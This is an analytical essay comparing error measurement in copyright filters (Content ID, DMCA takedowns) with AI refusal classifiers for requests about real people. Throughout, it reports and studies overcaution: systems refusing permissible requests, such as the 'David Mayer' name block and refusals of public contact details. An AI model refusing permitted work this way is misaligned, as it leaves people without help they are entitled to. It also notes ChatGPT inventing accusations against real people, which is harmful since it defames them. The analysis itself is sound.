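# What error rates in automated copyright enforcement imply for AI systems that refuse content about real people

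## How copyright filters and AI refusals about real people work

Automated copyright enforcement uses software to find online material that may infringe copyright and to block it, remove it or redirect its advertising income. Large platforms have used such software for nearly two decades, and there is now a public record of how often it errs, who exploits it and how people appeal its decisions. AI developers took up a comparable task more recently. A system such as ChatGPT can draw a realistic picture of a named politician, look up a stranger's phone number or write a false accusation against a doctor. To prevent harmful uses, developers run refusal classifiers, which are models or rules that decide whether the system declines a request or withholds an output. These classifiers also stop harmless requests, and developers publish much less about those mistakes than YouTube publishes about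 its copyright claims.

A developer that must refuse some content about real people can learn from the record of copyright enforcement. That record comes from two different procedures, a legal process that starts with a complaint and a private matching system that starts with an upload.

### Notice and takedown

A website that hosts other people's uploads could owe damages when those uploads infringe copyright. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law of 1998, limits that liability for sites that cooperate with copyright owners. Lawyers call the protection a safe harbour. The site need not search for infringement itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, but it must act once an owner properly complains. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out five steps:

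1. The copyright owner or an agent sends a takedown notice. It identifies the work and the offending material, gives contact details and a signature, and states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use.
2. The platform removes the material or disables access to it "expeditiously". The Copyright Office gives no number of hours, but expects large providers to move faster than small ones.
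3. The platform promptly tells the uploader.
4. The uploader may reply with a counter-notice, which asks for the material back. The uploader must swear, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, and must give a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
5. The platform restores the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the claimant reports that it has sued.

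The law never requires the platform to judge whether the upload infringes. The platform removes the material on the claimant's word, and a judge considers the matter only if the claimant goes to court. The claimant must state under penalty of perjury that it may act for the owner, and the uploader must state under the same penalty that they believe the removal was wrong. Either can owe damages for a knowing misrepresentation. A platform may refuse to comply, but if it ignores a valid notice it risks losing its safe harbour, whereas it loses very little by removing a lawful video for two weeks.

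US law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use" for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and teaching. Courts decide each case by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. A takedown notice, especially one written by software, cannot settle whether a use is fair. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reported that Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025. Fifteen years earlier the figure was 250,000 a year, and automated reporting drove the increase.

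The procedure does little for the people who appear in the material. People usually do not own the copyright in photographs that others took of them, so the U.S. Copyright Office directs those who want pictures of themselves removed to state laws on privacy, publicity and revenge pornography, or to the site's own terms.

### Content ID

YouTube's matching system, Content ID, acts before anyone complains. Copyright owners supply reference files, which are copies of the works they want to protect. YouTube makes a digital fingerprint of each file, a compact signature of its sound or picture, and scans uploads for matches. A match produces a claim, which triggers the action the owner chose in advance. YouTube's *How Content ID works* lists three options: block the video, run advertisements on it and collect the income, or leave it up and track its viewing figures. The owner can choose differently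 for each country, so a video may earn money for a record label in France and be blocked in Japan.

Owners also decide how much copying triggers a claim. YouTube's *Best practices for references* describes settings that let an owner base claims on how much of the upload matches and how much of the reference file appears in it, each measured by length or percentage, and on whether the sound, the picture or both match. For instance, an owner could claim every video with more than thirty seconds of a song and send shorter matches to a member of staff. YouTube bars some material from being used for matching, including public-domain footage, works that the owner licenses non-exclusively, and recordings too generic to tell apart.

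A Content ID claim is milder than a takedown because it usually leaves the uploader's account untouched, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, whereas a valid removal request brings a "copyright strike" against the channel. In the second half of 2022, copyright owners chose to take advertising income in over 90% of claims, so a mistaken claim typically cost the uploader income rather than blocking the video. However, any active claim blocks a short vertical video of one to three minutes, whatever the owner chose. An uploader can dispute a claim, but an owner who disagrees can answer with a removal request.

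Few rights holders can use Content ID. YouTube admits those with exclusive rights to a large body of work that users often upload, and 7,791 had access at the end of 2023, while any user with an account could submit a removal request through a web form. Yet in the second half of that year YouTube counted about 1.02 billion Content ID claims, which made up 99.3% of all copyright actions on the site. Removal requests of every kind made up the other 0.7%. YouTube's figures on copyright errors are therefore mostly about a private system run under its own rules, and only a small part are about the procedure that Congress wrote.

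YouTube has since applied the same technique to faces. A creator who enrols in its likeness detection supplies a government identity document and a short video of their face, and YouTube searches new uploads for that face. Some of the matches are genuine footage. YouTube takes no action on a match unless the person reviews the video and asks for its removal. It then considers, among other things, whether the video is parody or satire. PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over* reported that YouTube extended the tool to all adult creators in 2026, and YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* announced a pilot for officials, candidates and reporters.

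### The layers of an AI refusal

An AI developer has no reference file for a picture that does not exist yet. Its classifiers compare requests and outputs with a written policy instead. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the company's image generator in September, describes three points at which a request can fail:

1. Before generation, a language model checks whether the request violates policy. If it does, the request never reaches the image generator.
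2. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, monitors the inputs: the text and any picture that the user has uploaded. It can assess the two in combination, since an innocent photograph and an innocent-looking instruction may add up to a malicious edit.
3. The same monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a neighbour and types "make this look like a police mugshot". The first check may pass the text because it names nobody. The input monitor checks the photograph as well. If that also passes, the output monitor can still check the result, a realistic picture of a real woman apparently under arrest.

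Because any layer can stop a request, an extra layer can catch harmful images that the others missed, but it can also block harmless ones that the others would have allowed. It cannot reverse another layer's mistaken refusal. Instead of refusing, the system may also produce a safe picture in place of the one the user wanted. That is a good result if the request was harmful, but if it was legitimate, the user still doesn't get the picture they asked for, and a count of refusals would not include that error.

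OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card describes similar input and output checks for video. In conversation, the chat model itself can also decline a request, which was the first safeguard in OpenAI's March 2025 image generator.

The policy behind these layers has changed more than their arrangement. OpenAI tried to stop its earlier DALL·E image models from producing any picture of a public figure. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) replaced that rule with narrower ones against, for example, erotic or hateful images, in order to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at the company, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that broad restrictions feel safest, but the loss they cause is hard to see because it consists of things that people never get to make. The company also did not want to decide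 who was important enough for special protection, so it created an opt-out list for people who do not want its models to depict them. That list is the part of the AI arrangement most like a copyright filter's register of reference files.

### What a classifier has to tell apart

A system can enforce a blanket ban on public figures just by recognising them. Narrower rules require it to judge how a picture or text affects the person it is about, called the subject below. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit harassment, defamation, non-consensual intimate content, the unauthorised spreading of private information, and the use of someone's likeness without consent in ways that could "confuse authenticity". Biography, news and satire are ordinary activities, but they can break any of these rules. The pairs below illustrate the difference between acceptable and prohibited content.

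| Kind of request | Permissible | Impermissible |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate imagery | Advice for a woman who wants a website to remove a fake nude of her | A nude picture of a named colleague |
| Deceptive realistic images | A realistic picture of a president riding a dinosaur | A realistic "press photograph" of the president's arrest, when no arrest took place |
| Private data | The office telephone number of the mayor of Toronto | The mayor's personal mobile number |
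| Damaging factual claims | A summary, with a citation, of a surgeon's conviction for fraud | An article accusing a named surgeon of a fraud that never happened |
| Ordinary biography | A novelist's education, career and books | A profile of a private person that combines her address, daily routine and medical history |
| News | A summary of press reports on a minister's trial | A fake report of the trial with invented quotations from a real witness |
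| Criticism and satire | A cartoon of a prime minister as a weathervane | A week's supply of abusive messages to send to a local councillor |

The mayor example comes from OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The Model Spec marks it as wrong to refuse to give the mayor's office number on privacy grounds, or to refuse to list estate agents in a Texas town, though a cautious designer might have accepted both refusals. Both requests are for contact details of identifiable people, as is the request for the private mobile number. The wording is nearly the same, but the requests differ in what the subject has chosen to make public. In the surgeon example, the difference is whether the accusation is true, which can't be determined from the request.

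Some cases have no settled answer. In October 2025 OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in its Sora video tool after users made videos that his estate found disrespectful. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) reported that the company acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in showing historical figures but held that public figures and their families should have the final say. The company's rules now prohibited a respectful classroom video of King that they had previously allowed.

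### Measuring the errors

A false positive is a permissible item that a platform's filter removes (over-removal) or an AI system refuses (over-refusal). A false negative is an impermissible item that gets through. Both terms depend on a standard for what is permissible. For copyright, the natural standard is the law, including fair use. When OpenAI tests for over-refusal, it counts refusals of requests that comply with its own policies, so a refusal that the policy requires never counts as an error, even if the policy is unreasonable. Refusing the King video would have counted as a false positive before the pause and as a correct refusal after it.

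The other measures come from simple counts. The following table uses made-up figures for 10,000 requests about real people.

| | Refused | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impermissible requests | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Permissible requests | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all requests that are impermissible, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of impermissible requests that the filter catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) applies the idea of recall to a whole stack of filters, counting a violating image as caught if either the prompt layer or the image layer would have stopped it. Precision is the share of refusals that are correct, here 90 of 189, or about 48%. The false positive rate, which is easy to confuse with precision, is the share of permissible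 requests that the filter refuses, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%.

So this filter treats 99 out of every 100 legitimate requesters correctly, and more than half of its refusals are still mistakes. The cause is the base rate. Writing *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If 1% of requests are impermissible (*b* = 0.01), recall is 90% (*r* = 0.9) and the false positive rate is 1% (*f* = 0.01), precision is 0.009 / 0.0189, or 48%. On a test set in which half the requests are impermissible, the same filter with the same recall and false positive rate has a precision of 99%, because out of 10,000 requests it refuses 4,500 correctly and 50 wrongly. Developers' safety tests tend to resemble the second case. OpenAI built the main test for Images 2.5 from prompts meant to produce violating images, and cautions that the results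 do not reflect how often such prompts occur in real use. A test made up only of such prompts can measure what gets through the filter, but not how often the filter refuses legitimate requests, because it contains none.

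## Recognising a work or a person does not settle whether the use is allowed

A Content ID match shows only that part of an upload resembles part of a reference file. The use infringes only if copyright still protects the work in the country concerned, the claimant owns that copyright or acts for the owner, the uploader has no licence, and no exception such as fair use applies. Comparing two recordings gives software almost none of this information. *Engstrom and Feamster (2017)*, an entry in the Copyright Evidence database of copyright research, summarises a study of the common filtering technologies and reports that they can identify what a file contains but not whether the use infringes. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) describes the same limit.

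Lester and Pachamanova (2017), in *The Dilemma of False Positives*, illustrate the gap with an invented folk singer, Elaine, who uploads an anti-war song with four tracks:

- The rhythm is a stock loop from GarageBand, Apple's music software. Another songwriter, José, has used the same loop, and Apple's licence lets both of them do so.
- The background is traffic noise that Elaine recorded in San Francisco. It sounds like a well-known piece that Jennifer, a sound artist, made from traffic in New York.
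- Elaine sings the first three words of "We Shall Overcome". When the article appeared, a publisher said it owned the song and others said it was in the public domain.
- A three-second clip comes from somebody else's TED Talk, which raises a question of fair use.

A filter could match all four tracks, but whether each use is allowed would depend on a different issue: a licence, a chance resemblance, an ownership dispute or an exception. The answer can also change while the recording stays the same. The publisher of "We Shall Overcome" gave up its claim in 2018, so the three words that were legally risky to sing in 2017 are now free to sing. Lester and Pachamanova note that some enforcement programs advertise effectiveness of nearly 100%. Even if that figure is accurate for recognising music, Elaine cannot use it to determine whether she has infringed.

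The problem also arises with real videos and expert uploaders. New York University's Engelberg Center, which studies innovation law, posted a video from a conference on how lawyers prove copyright infringement. The speakers had played parts of songs to demonstrate how such comparisons work, and Content ID flagged the songs. It identified them correctly but had no means of recognising that they were part of a law lecture. Weinberg (2020), writing for the center after YouTube restored the video, argued that if the most expensive copyright filter ever built has such flaws, smaller sites' filters will probably be worse.

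### The audit of Content ID

In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert measured how often Content ID reaches the right legal result. They uploaded several thousand test videos, only some of which it should have flagged, and kept them private so the public could not watch and report them. Content ID flagged about 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed about 45% of those it should have flagged.

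It flagged 55% of the infringing videos and 45% of the lawful ones, so a flag was only weak evidence of infringement in this set of videos.

These are rates among test uploads, and they do not mean that 45% of all Content ID claims are wrong. Most ordinary uploads, such as a film of a birthday party with no music playing, contain nothing that resembles a registered work. Even for uploads like those in the test, the share of claims that are wrong depends on the base rate. The formula for precision in the previous section gives the following results for a recall of 55% and a false positive rate of 45%:

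| Share of uploads that infringe | Share of claims that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 92% |

So the audit doesn't establish whether most of the system's claims are right or wrong. It does show that Content ID can do badly on both kinds of error at once, with many wrongful removals and a lot of missed infringement, even though people often describe filtering as a trade-off in which a platform accepts more of the first to reduce the second.

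Bechtold and colleagues attribute the wrongful flags to "copyright trolls", people who claim works they have no right to. They attribute the imbalances in enforcement primarily to YouTube's rules about who may use Content ID. Major labels use the system more effectively than independent ones, and their music gets better protection. The researchers call the fingerprint technology advanced and do not mainly blame it for these problems.

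The audit's figures could arise even if the matching software never made a mistake. Suppose it checks 100 lawful videos, 45 of which contain music that somebody has wrongly registered, and 100 infringing videos, 45 of which copy songs whose owners could not register them. It would flag 45 of the lawful videos and miss 45 of the infringing ones, exactly as in the audit. Better matching would not change either number. YouTube could improve them only by removing bad reference files and admitting more of the missing ones. These two remedies may conflict, because making it easier for honest musicians to register their songs also makes it easier for trolls to register music they don't own.

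Trolls submit some bad reference files, but Google's *Transparency Report* explains that partners also deliver them by accident, for instance a news broadcast that includes public-domain footage, or a song built on a licensed beat. Suppose two rappers each pay for a non-exclusive licence to the same beat. The first registers her finished song as a reference file, and the second uploads his. Content ID correctly finds the beat in both, and the first rapper may receive the second rapper's advertising income although neither has done anything dishonest. EFF, a US digital-rights group, described this as a big problem because it heard of it so often while researching Content ID.

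### Tests with old music

In 2018, Ulrich Kaiser, a German professor of music, had difficulty putting free recordings of classical music online for students. He had chosen recordings that he believed were out of copyright under German law, because the composers had been dead for more than seventy years and the recordings had first appeared before 1963.

Kaiser's first upload, a video about the project with examples of the music in the background, drew a claim in less than three minutes. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*, the claim concerned a performance, first published in 1962, of a piece by the seventeenth-century composer Biber. Kaiser disputed it and won. He then opened a separate account called "Labeltest" and uploaded excerpts from Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, which quickly drew more claims. Another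 claim followed for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Kaiser, quoted in Techdirt's *How The EU May Be About To Kill The Public Domain*, identifies the recording as a 1961 release by the Berlin Philharmonic under Lorin Maazel. The claimant let the video stay up but reserved the right to run advertisements on it.

Kaiser disputed all the claims and got all but two removed. YouTube did not take the videos down, contrary to some reports at the time, but he could no longer publish them under a Creative Commons licence. The licence would have let other teachers copy and reuse the videos, which was the purpose of the project.

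Kaiser's results give no error rate, because he tested only a handful of recordings and did so because he already suspected a problem. A Techdirt reader also pointed out that the same recordings were probably still under copyright in the United States, and the article's author accepted the point. Naxos, a classical label, was withholding some much older recordings from American customers for that reason. The same match on the Maazel recording could therefore have supported a valid claim in the United States but not in Germany. Bechtold and colleagues found more generally that Content ID fails to account for regional differences in copyright. Country-by-country settings help only if the rights holder knows and admits where its rights have expired.

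Berkowitz (2023), in *Algorithmic (In)Tolerance*, also used Beethoven's music in an experiment to estimate the false positive rates of Content ID and of Rights Manager, Facebook's equivalent. The music suits such a test because Beethoven died in 1827, so nobody can own his compositions, and any valid claim has to rest on a particular recording or arrangement. Berkowitz is concerned with how mistakes harm independent artists, who may lose income to the wrong claimant, lose the video, or spend time on disputes.

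Filters can also mistake one performer for another. *Classical Musicians v. Copyright Bots* describes filters that cannot distinguish a copyrighted recording from a musician's own new performance of a public-domain work. In 2018 Sony Music claimed a Facebook video of the pianist James Rhodes playing Bach. Two competent pianists who play the same notes at a similar speed sound alike, which apparently confused the software. The matches in Elaine's case and the law school's could be entirely accurate, but this one identified the right piece and the wrong pianist. Record companies cannot easily prevent such mistakes either. A manager at Naxos told the Daily Herald that the company was "at the mercy of automation" in meeting its obligations to the labels it represents.

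### From recognising a work to recognising a person

The argument so far has three steps:

1. A filter detects that an item resembles something on a register.
2. Whether the use is permissible depends on further facts that the resemblance does not supply.
3. A filter that acts on resemblance alone will therefore make mistakes that better recognition cannot cure.

Each step needs checking before it applies to AI refusals about real people.

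An AI system's opt-out list is a close counterpart to the register. But a refusal classifier that applies a written policy may never need to identify the subject, and it may refuse a harmful request about someone who is not on any list.

The missing facts are different, but there are at least as many of them. Four matter most often:

- **Consent.** A minister's press office and a hoaxer can upload the same portrait with the same instruction.
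- **Truth.** "Write that the minister hid a loan from parliament" is a request for journalism if she hid one, and for a false accusation if she did not.
- **Public interest.** The terms of that loan may matter to voters if she sets the rules for banks. The terms of her retired neighbour's loan do not.
- **Satire.** A joke about the minister is harmless in a way that a hoax is not, but only if the audience can see that it is a joke.

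Knowing who the subject is helps with public interest, since a minister's official conduct is almost by definition a public matter, but it does little for the other three. Copyright law also gives the platform some help that an AI developer lacks, because a takedown notice comes from somebody who asserts a right. When a stranger asks ChatGPT for a picture of the minister, the minister usually doesn't know about the request, so nobody can tell the developer whether she agreed.

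An AI system that refuses as soon as it recognises a protected person will block allowed uses along with forbidden ones, as the copyright filter does. If it also judges the use before refusing, it will block allowed uses only when it misjudges them.

### Four requests about one politician

Suppose that Joan Pritchard, an invented finance minister, presents a budget. Four people ask an image or video system for the following:

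| Request | Correct decision | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A news illustration of Pritchard delivering the budget in parliament | Allow | She did deliver it, and the picture does not mislead |
| A caricature of Pritchard picking a taxpayer's pocket | Allow | Nobody would take the drawing for a record of an event |
| A realistic video of Pritchard confessing to a bribe | Refuse | She never confessed, and viewers would believe that she had |
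| A nude picture of Pritchard | Refuse | She has not consented |

A perfect face recogniser identifies Pritchard in all four pictures. If the developer blocks every picture of her, it wrongly refuses two of them, but if it blocks none, it lets two harmful ones through. Improving the recogniser can't prevent these errors, because it has already identified her correctly each time.

The caricature and the confession both accuse Pritchard of dishonesty about money, and both show something that never happened, so a classifier trained to look for damaging accusations might well treat them alike. They differ in whether a viewer would mistake the result for evidence. The system can often infer that from the style the user asks for, although the line between them is not fixed. A photorealistic picture of Pritchard with her hand in a stranger's coat might fool someone who saw it without its caption.

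Truth matters for the news illustration and the confession, but it does not completely settle whether either should be allowed. If Pritchard really did confess in a courtroom without cameras, and a broadcaster wanted a reconstruction, the words would be accurate but the footage would still be invented. A cautious developer might allow a drawing or a permanently labelled video, and refuse an unlabelled clip that looks like leaked courtroom footage.

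The nude picture is an easier case than the others, and the copyright lesson applies less to it. Truth, public importance and comic intent do not make such an image of a real woman acceptable without her consent, which an AI system usually cannot verify. The developer can therefore refuse the whole category and make few mistakes. The rule does not depend on knowing the woman's name, so it protects an unknown woman in an uploaded photograph just as well. Copyright has a near equivalent in the stranger who uploads a complete copy of a film on the day of its release. There are hardly any innocent explanations for such an upload, so a match is almost enough to establish that it is not allowed.

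Recognising a work or a person is therefore a reliable sign that a use is not allowed only where nearly every use is impermissible. It is less reliable where people have many legitimate reasons for the same kind of request. For example, people ask for content about politicians for news, criticism, school projects and jokes.

### Names that ChatGPT would not write

The discussion of Pritchard assumed that the system had recognised the right person. Around the end of November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Its replies started normally but stopped at the name, and an error message replaced them. People soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

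There was a plausible reason to block some of these names. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had described him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Turley, an American law professor, wrote in the same year that ChatGPT had invented an accusation of sexual harassment against him. Blocking their names would have stopped the chatbot from repeating those falsehoods, but also from correcting them.

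Nobody outside OpenAI knew which David Mayer the block was supposed to protect, if any. Many users guessed David Mayer de Rothschild, a British environmentalist, who said he had not requested it. Others suggested the theatre historian David Mayer, who died in 2023. He had earlier had problems because a Chechen militant used "David Mayer" as an alias, which was then added to a US security list. There is no good evidence that either man was the reason for the block.

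OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake and that it was working on a fix. It added that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, but it did not explain how the tool worked or how names came to be flagged. Within days ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, but several of the other names still stopped it. The episode is two years old and is little evidence of how OpenAI's current filters treat names, but it remains a clear public example of a rule that acted only on recognising a name.

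A name is a much weaker identifier than an audio fingerprint, because unrelated people often have the same name and unrelated recordings seldom produce the same fingerprint. If 200 people share a name and one of them has asked for protection, a developer who blocks the name blocks it for all 200.

If people ask about all 200 equally often, say once a month each, the system refuses 200 requests a month, and 199 of those concern the wrong person. Its precision is at most 0.5%, although it catches every request that names the protected person.

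Equal interest is unrealistic, since someone who asks for protection is likely to be better known than the rest. Suppose instead that the protected person attracts 1,000 requests a month, 50 of them impermissible, and each of the other 199 people still attracts one harmless request. The system now refuses 1,199 requests:

| Requests that the block stops | Number |
|---|---|
| Impermissible, about the protected person | 50 |
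| Permissible, about the protected person | 950 |
| Permissible, about the other 199 people | 199 |

Precision is 50 out of 1,199, or about 4%. Of the mistakes, 950 now come from treating recognition as a decision about the use, and only 199 come from confusing one person with another. If the developer's policy is to honour the opt-out completely, so that every request about the protected person counts as impermissible, precision rises to 1,000 out of 1,199, or 83%. But the system still refuses every request about the other 199 people, who never asked for protection, including a request from a namesake who wants help with her own CV.

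An average over all requests would not show this. In a system that handles a hundred million requests, 199 wrongful refusals do not visibly change the overall false positive rate, even though the rate for the people concerned is 100%.

The developer can reduce the confusion by storing more than a name. An occupation and a home town would separate most of the 200, and a photograph would separate nearly all of them for image requests. But the developer would then have to hold more personal data about someone who came to it for privacy, a problem YouTube's likeness detection already has. The extra details also wouldn't stop a user who knows the name is blocked from misspelling it or asking about "the mayor who was in the bribery case". Like Content ID in the audit, a name block can stop many harmless items and miss many harmful ones.

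### How far context helps

A good reply to this argument is that a language model can read, whereas a fingerprint matcher compares sounds or pictures. The model can tell that a request is for a cartoon, or that the David Mayer in a letter of application is applying for a job in Leeds. If it can search the web, it can check whether Pritchard gave a speech on Tuesday. The 45% figures from the audit therefore can't be used to predict the error rate of a modern refusal classifier.

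Most of that reply holds for a language model taken alone, but another layer can still refuse what the model would allow.

In the David Mayer case, the reply began normally, which suggests that the language model would have answered but a cruder check cut it off. Even if a developer's model is excellent at judging context, the system can still make the same errors as a name list if the list overrides the model.

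Context can also be missing or false. The request seldom contains proof of consent, and a web search will not find a private agreement between a photographer and a model. A user who wants the fake confession can claim that it is for a satirical programme. If the system accepts such claims, hoaxers will learn to make them, but if it ignores them, real satirists gain nothing by explaining their purpose. The system also cannot control whether somebody later crops out the label and posts the video as news. A careful human reviewer given the same request would have the same difficulties.

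Existing copyright filters mostly detect overlap between works. Lester and Pachamanova recommend involving humans more in training the filters, and training the filters to distinguish infringing from non-infringing music. Language models make that proposal more realistic than it was in 2017, both for copyright and for requests about people.

A developer can test whether an AI system uses context well. One test is to keep the person the same and vary the use, by sending the four Pritchard requests in many different wordings. If the system refuses the caricature about as often as the confession, it is reacting to her identity or to the accusation rather than to the risk of deception. Another test is to keep the wording the same and vary the person, with a protected politician in one request and a plumber of the same name in the next. If the system refuses requests about this plumber well above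 the rate for plumbers with other names, it is confusing him with the politician.

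## Why few complaints do not show few errors

In 2025 YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims, and uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. That percentage measures how often uploaders complained, so it does not show that about one in every two hundred claims was wrong. Calculating an error rate would require the number of wrong claims, which YouTube's figures do not include.

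They do include the outcome of the disputes. Uploaders won 67.42% of them, so disputes undid about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. That leaves 2.49 billion claims that nobody disputed, and some of those were presumably wrong too. Writing *d* for the share of claims that uploaders disputed, *w* for the share of disputed claims that were wrong, and *u* for the share of undisputed claims that were wrong:

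error rate = *dw* + (1 − *d*)*u*

YouTube's figures give a *d* of 0.0051 and suggest a *w* of about 0.67, but they give no value for *u*. The result depends on what one assumes about it:

| Assumed share of undisputed claims that were wrong | Wrong claims in total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| 1% | 33.6 million | 1.3% |
| 5% | 133 million | 5.3% |

Whether uploaders were right in every dispute or in none changes the overall error rate by at most about half a percentage point. The error rate therefore depends almost entirely on the claims that nobody disputed. The Content ID audit by Bechtold and colleagues can't be used to estimate the error rate among those claims, because its test videos were not a random sample of the claims YouTube makes.

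### What it means to win a dispute

Even 0.35% is not a safe minimum. A claimant has thirty days to respond to a dispute, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. If the claimant upholds the claim or files a removal request, YouTube counts the dispute as resolved for the claimant. If the claimant releases the claim or does not respond in time, YouTube counts it as resolved for the uploader, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*.

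At this stage, the figures record what the claimant did, not a neutral person's decision about who was right. When a small label is too busy to answer a dispute, it loses a valid claim, which makes the 0.35% too high. But a copyright troll can also win by rejecting an honest dispute, at least until the uploader appeals, and that makes the figure too low.

Claimants may often let disputes expire without replying. Berkowitz followed 29 disputed claims, and the claimants released 8 of them and let the other 21 expire. Twenty-nine claims are far too few to support a general estimate, but if the same proportions held for all the disputes that uploaders won in 2025, claimants would have actively conceded only about 2.4 million, or 0.1% of all claims. Many of the expired claims may also have been wrong, because a claimant who expects to lose has little reason to reply.

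The count of disputes is also incomplete. In April 2024, Google counted the disputes over claims from the second half of 2023, but uploaders could still dispute those claims afterwards.

### Why people do not object

Uploaders appealed 9.9% of the removals that claimants requested through YouTube's public web form in 2025, filing just over 267,000 counter-notices. That is about nineteen times the dispute rate for Content ID, even though a counter-notice, unlike a Content ID dispute, is a sworn legal statement.

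Part of the difference may be real, since abuse of the web form is more common. But uploaders also have more to lose from a removal and its copyright strike than from a claim on a video's advertising income, which may be very small. Many people would let a wrong claim stand rather than spend an evening disputing it for so little money.

In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual Content ID claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The higher rate for manual claims could mean that people make more mistakes than the software, or that they handle the cases it can't settle, where an uploader has more to argue about.

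Better evidence on why people stay silent comes from Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, who surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of takedown notices. Only one of them received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and some large services that handled thousands of takedown notices received none. The respondents gave several reasons:

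- Most uploaders know little copyright law and can't judge the risk of replying.
- The notices sound threatening, and nobody wants to face a film studio's lawyers.
- A counter-notice gives the uploader's name and address to the claimant. One service described cases in which allegedly abusive former husbands filed complaints about their ex-wives' pictures to find out where the women lived.
- The material stays down for at least ten days, by which time a political advertisement or a small shop's sale may be over.

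One service permanently closed accounts after three strikes. Its users typically ignored the first two notices and became much more eager to send counter-notices when the third arrived. The third notice was not necessarily less accurate, but the uploader now stood to lose the account. The complaint rate can therefore change while the error rate stays the same.

Complaints can also be false. One rights holder had sent nearly 9,000 notices to Google over two years and received seven counter-notices. Two pointed out the sender's administrative errors. The other five came from torrent sites in Russia or Ukraine, which had correctly guessed that the rights holder would not sue them there. Treating each counter-notice as an error would have counted five false complaints and missed any mistake that nobody contested.

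When EFF criticised YouTube's first set of figures in 2021, it objected that dissatisfied users could not show their displeasure by leaving either, because YouTube was "the only game in town".

### Checking the notices themselves

Urban and colleagues also measured errors without relying on complaints. They obtained every takedown notice that services had sent to Lumen, a public archive, between May and October 2013. A single notice can list hundreds of web addresses, so they counted each request to remove one item separately. They drew a random sample of 1,826 from the 108,331,663 requests and, with a team of law students, compared the work the sender claimed to own with the material the sender wanted removed.

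The targeted material clearly did not match the copyrighted work in 4.2% of the requests. A notice about the singer Usher targeted the film *The House of Usher*. Another, about the television series *Girls*, targeted an episode of *New Girl*. A notice meant to protect *Real Time with Bill Maher* targeted the 280th page of search results for "real estate agent".

A larger group, 28.4% of the sample, raised questions about validity. In 15.4% of requests, the sender might not have met the legal requirements, usually because the notice did not properly identify the work or the material. A fair use defence was possible in 7.3%, and 2.3% concerned something other than copyright. Some requests had more than one problem.

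The two percentages support different conclusions. A notice that names the wrong film is a mistake on any view of copyright, but a notice about a remix that might be fair use could still be correct, and only a court could decide. So 28.4% should be reported as the share of requests that a person ought to review, not as the share that were false.

The researchers may also have missed some errors. In 26% of cases, the disputed material had disappeared by the time they looked, and they assumed the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise. If mismatches were as common among the missing pages as among the visible ones, the true rate would be closer to 5.7% than 4.2%.

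Several critics attacked the study soon after it appeared. The Register (2016) called it a lobbying effort and pointed to its funding from Google. The researchers had disclosed the Google funding and a grant from the Sloan Foundation, and stated that neither funder directed the work or saw the results before publication. The funding is a reason to check the method carefully, but it does not show that the method is wrong.

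IPWatchdog (2016) objected that 99.8% of the notices were addressed to Google Search, and Madigan and Hartline's *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate* made the same point. The critics are right that these notices are a poor guide to what happens on YouTube or Facebook, because a search engine only links to other people's pages. Urban and colleagues had said much the same, although headlines about "30%" of takedown notices omitted this limitation.

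Madigan and Hartline also object that the sample was only 1,826 requests out of 108 million. This is a weaker criticism, because the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the collection. The researchers gave a margin of error of 2.29 percentage points, which applies to a result near 50%. For a result of 4.2%, the margin is about 0.9 points. If the reviewers judged the sample correctly, the share of clear mismatches among all 108 million requests was therefore probably between 3.3% and 5.1%.

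They also argue that the notices cannot have been very hard to follow, since Google complied with 97.5% of requests. But compliance does not show that a request was right. If Google refused 2.5% of requests and 4.2% were clear mismatches, then even if every refusal was of a mismatch, Google still granted at least 1.7 mistaken requests in every hundred. This calculation is rough because the two percentages do not cover exactly the same requests.

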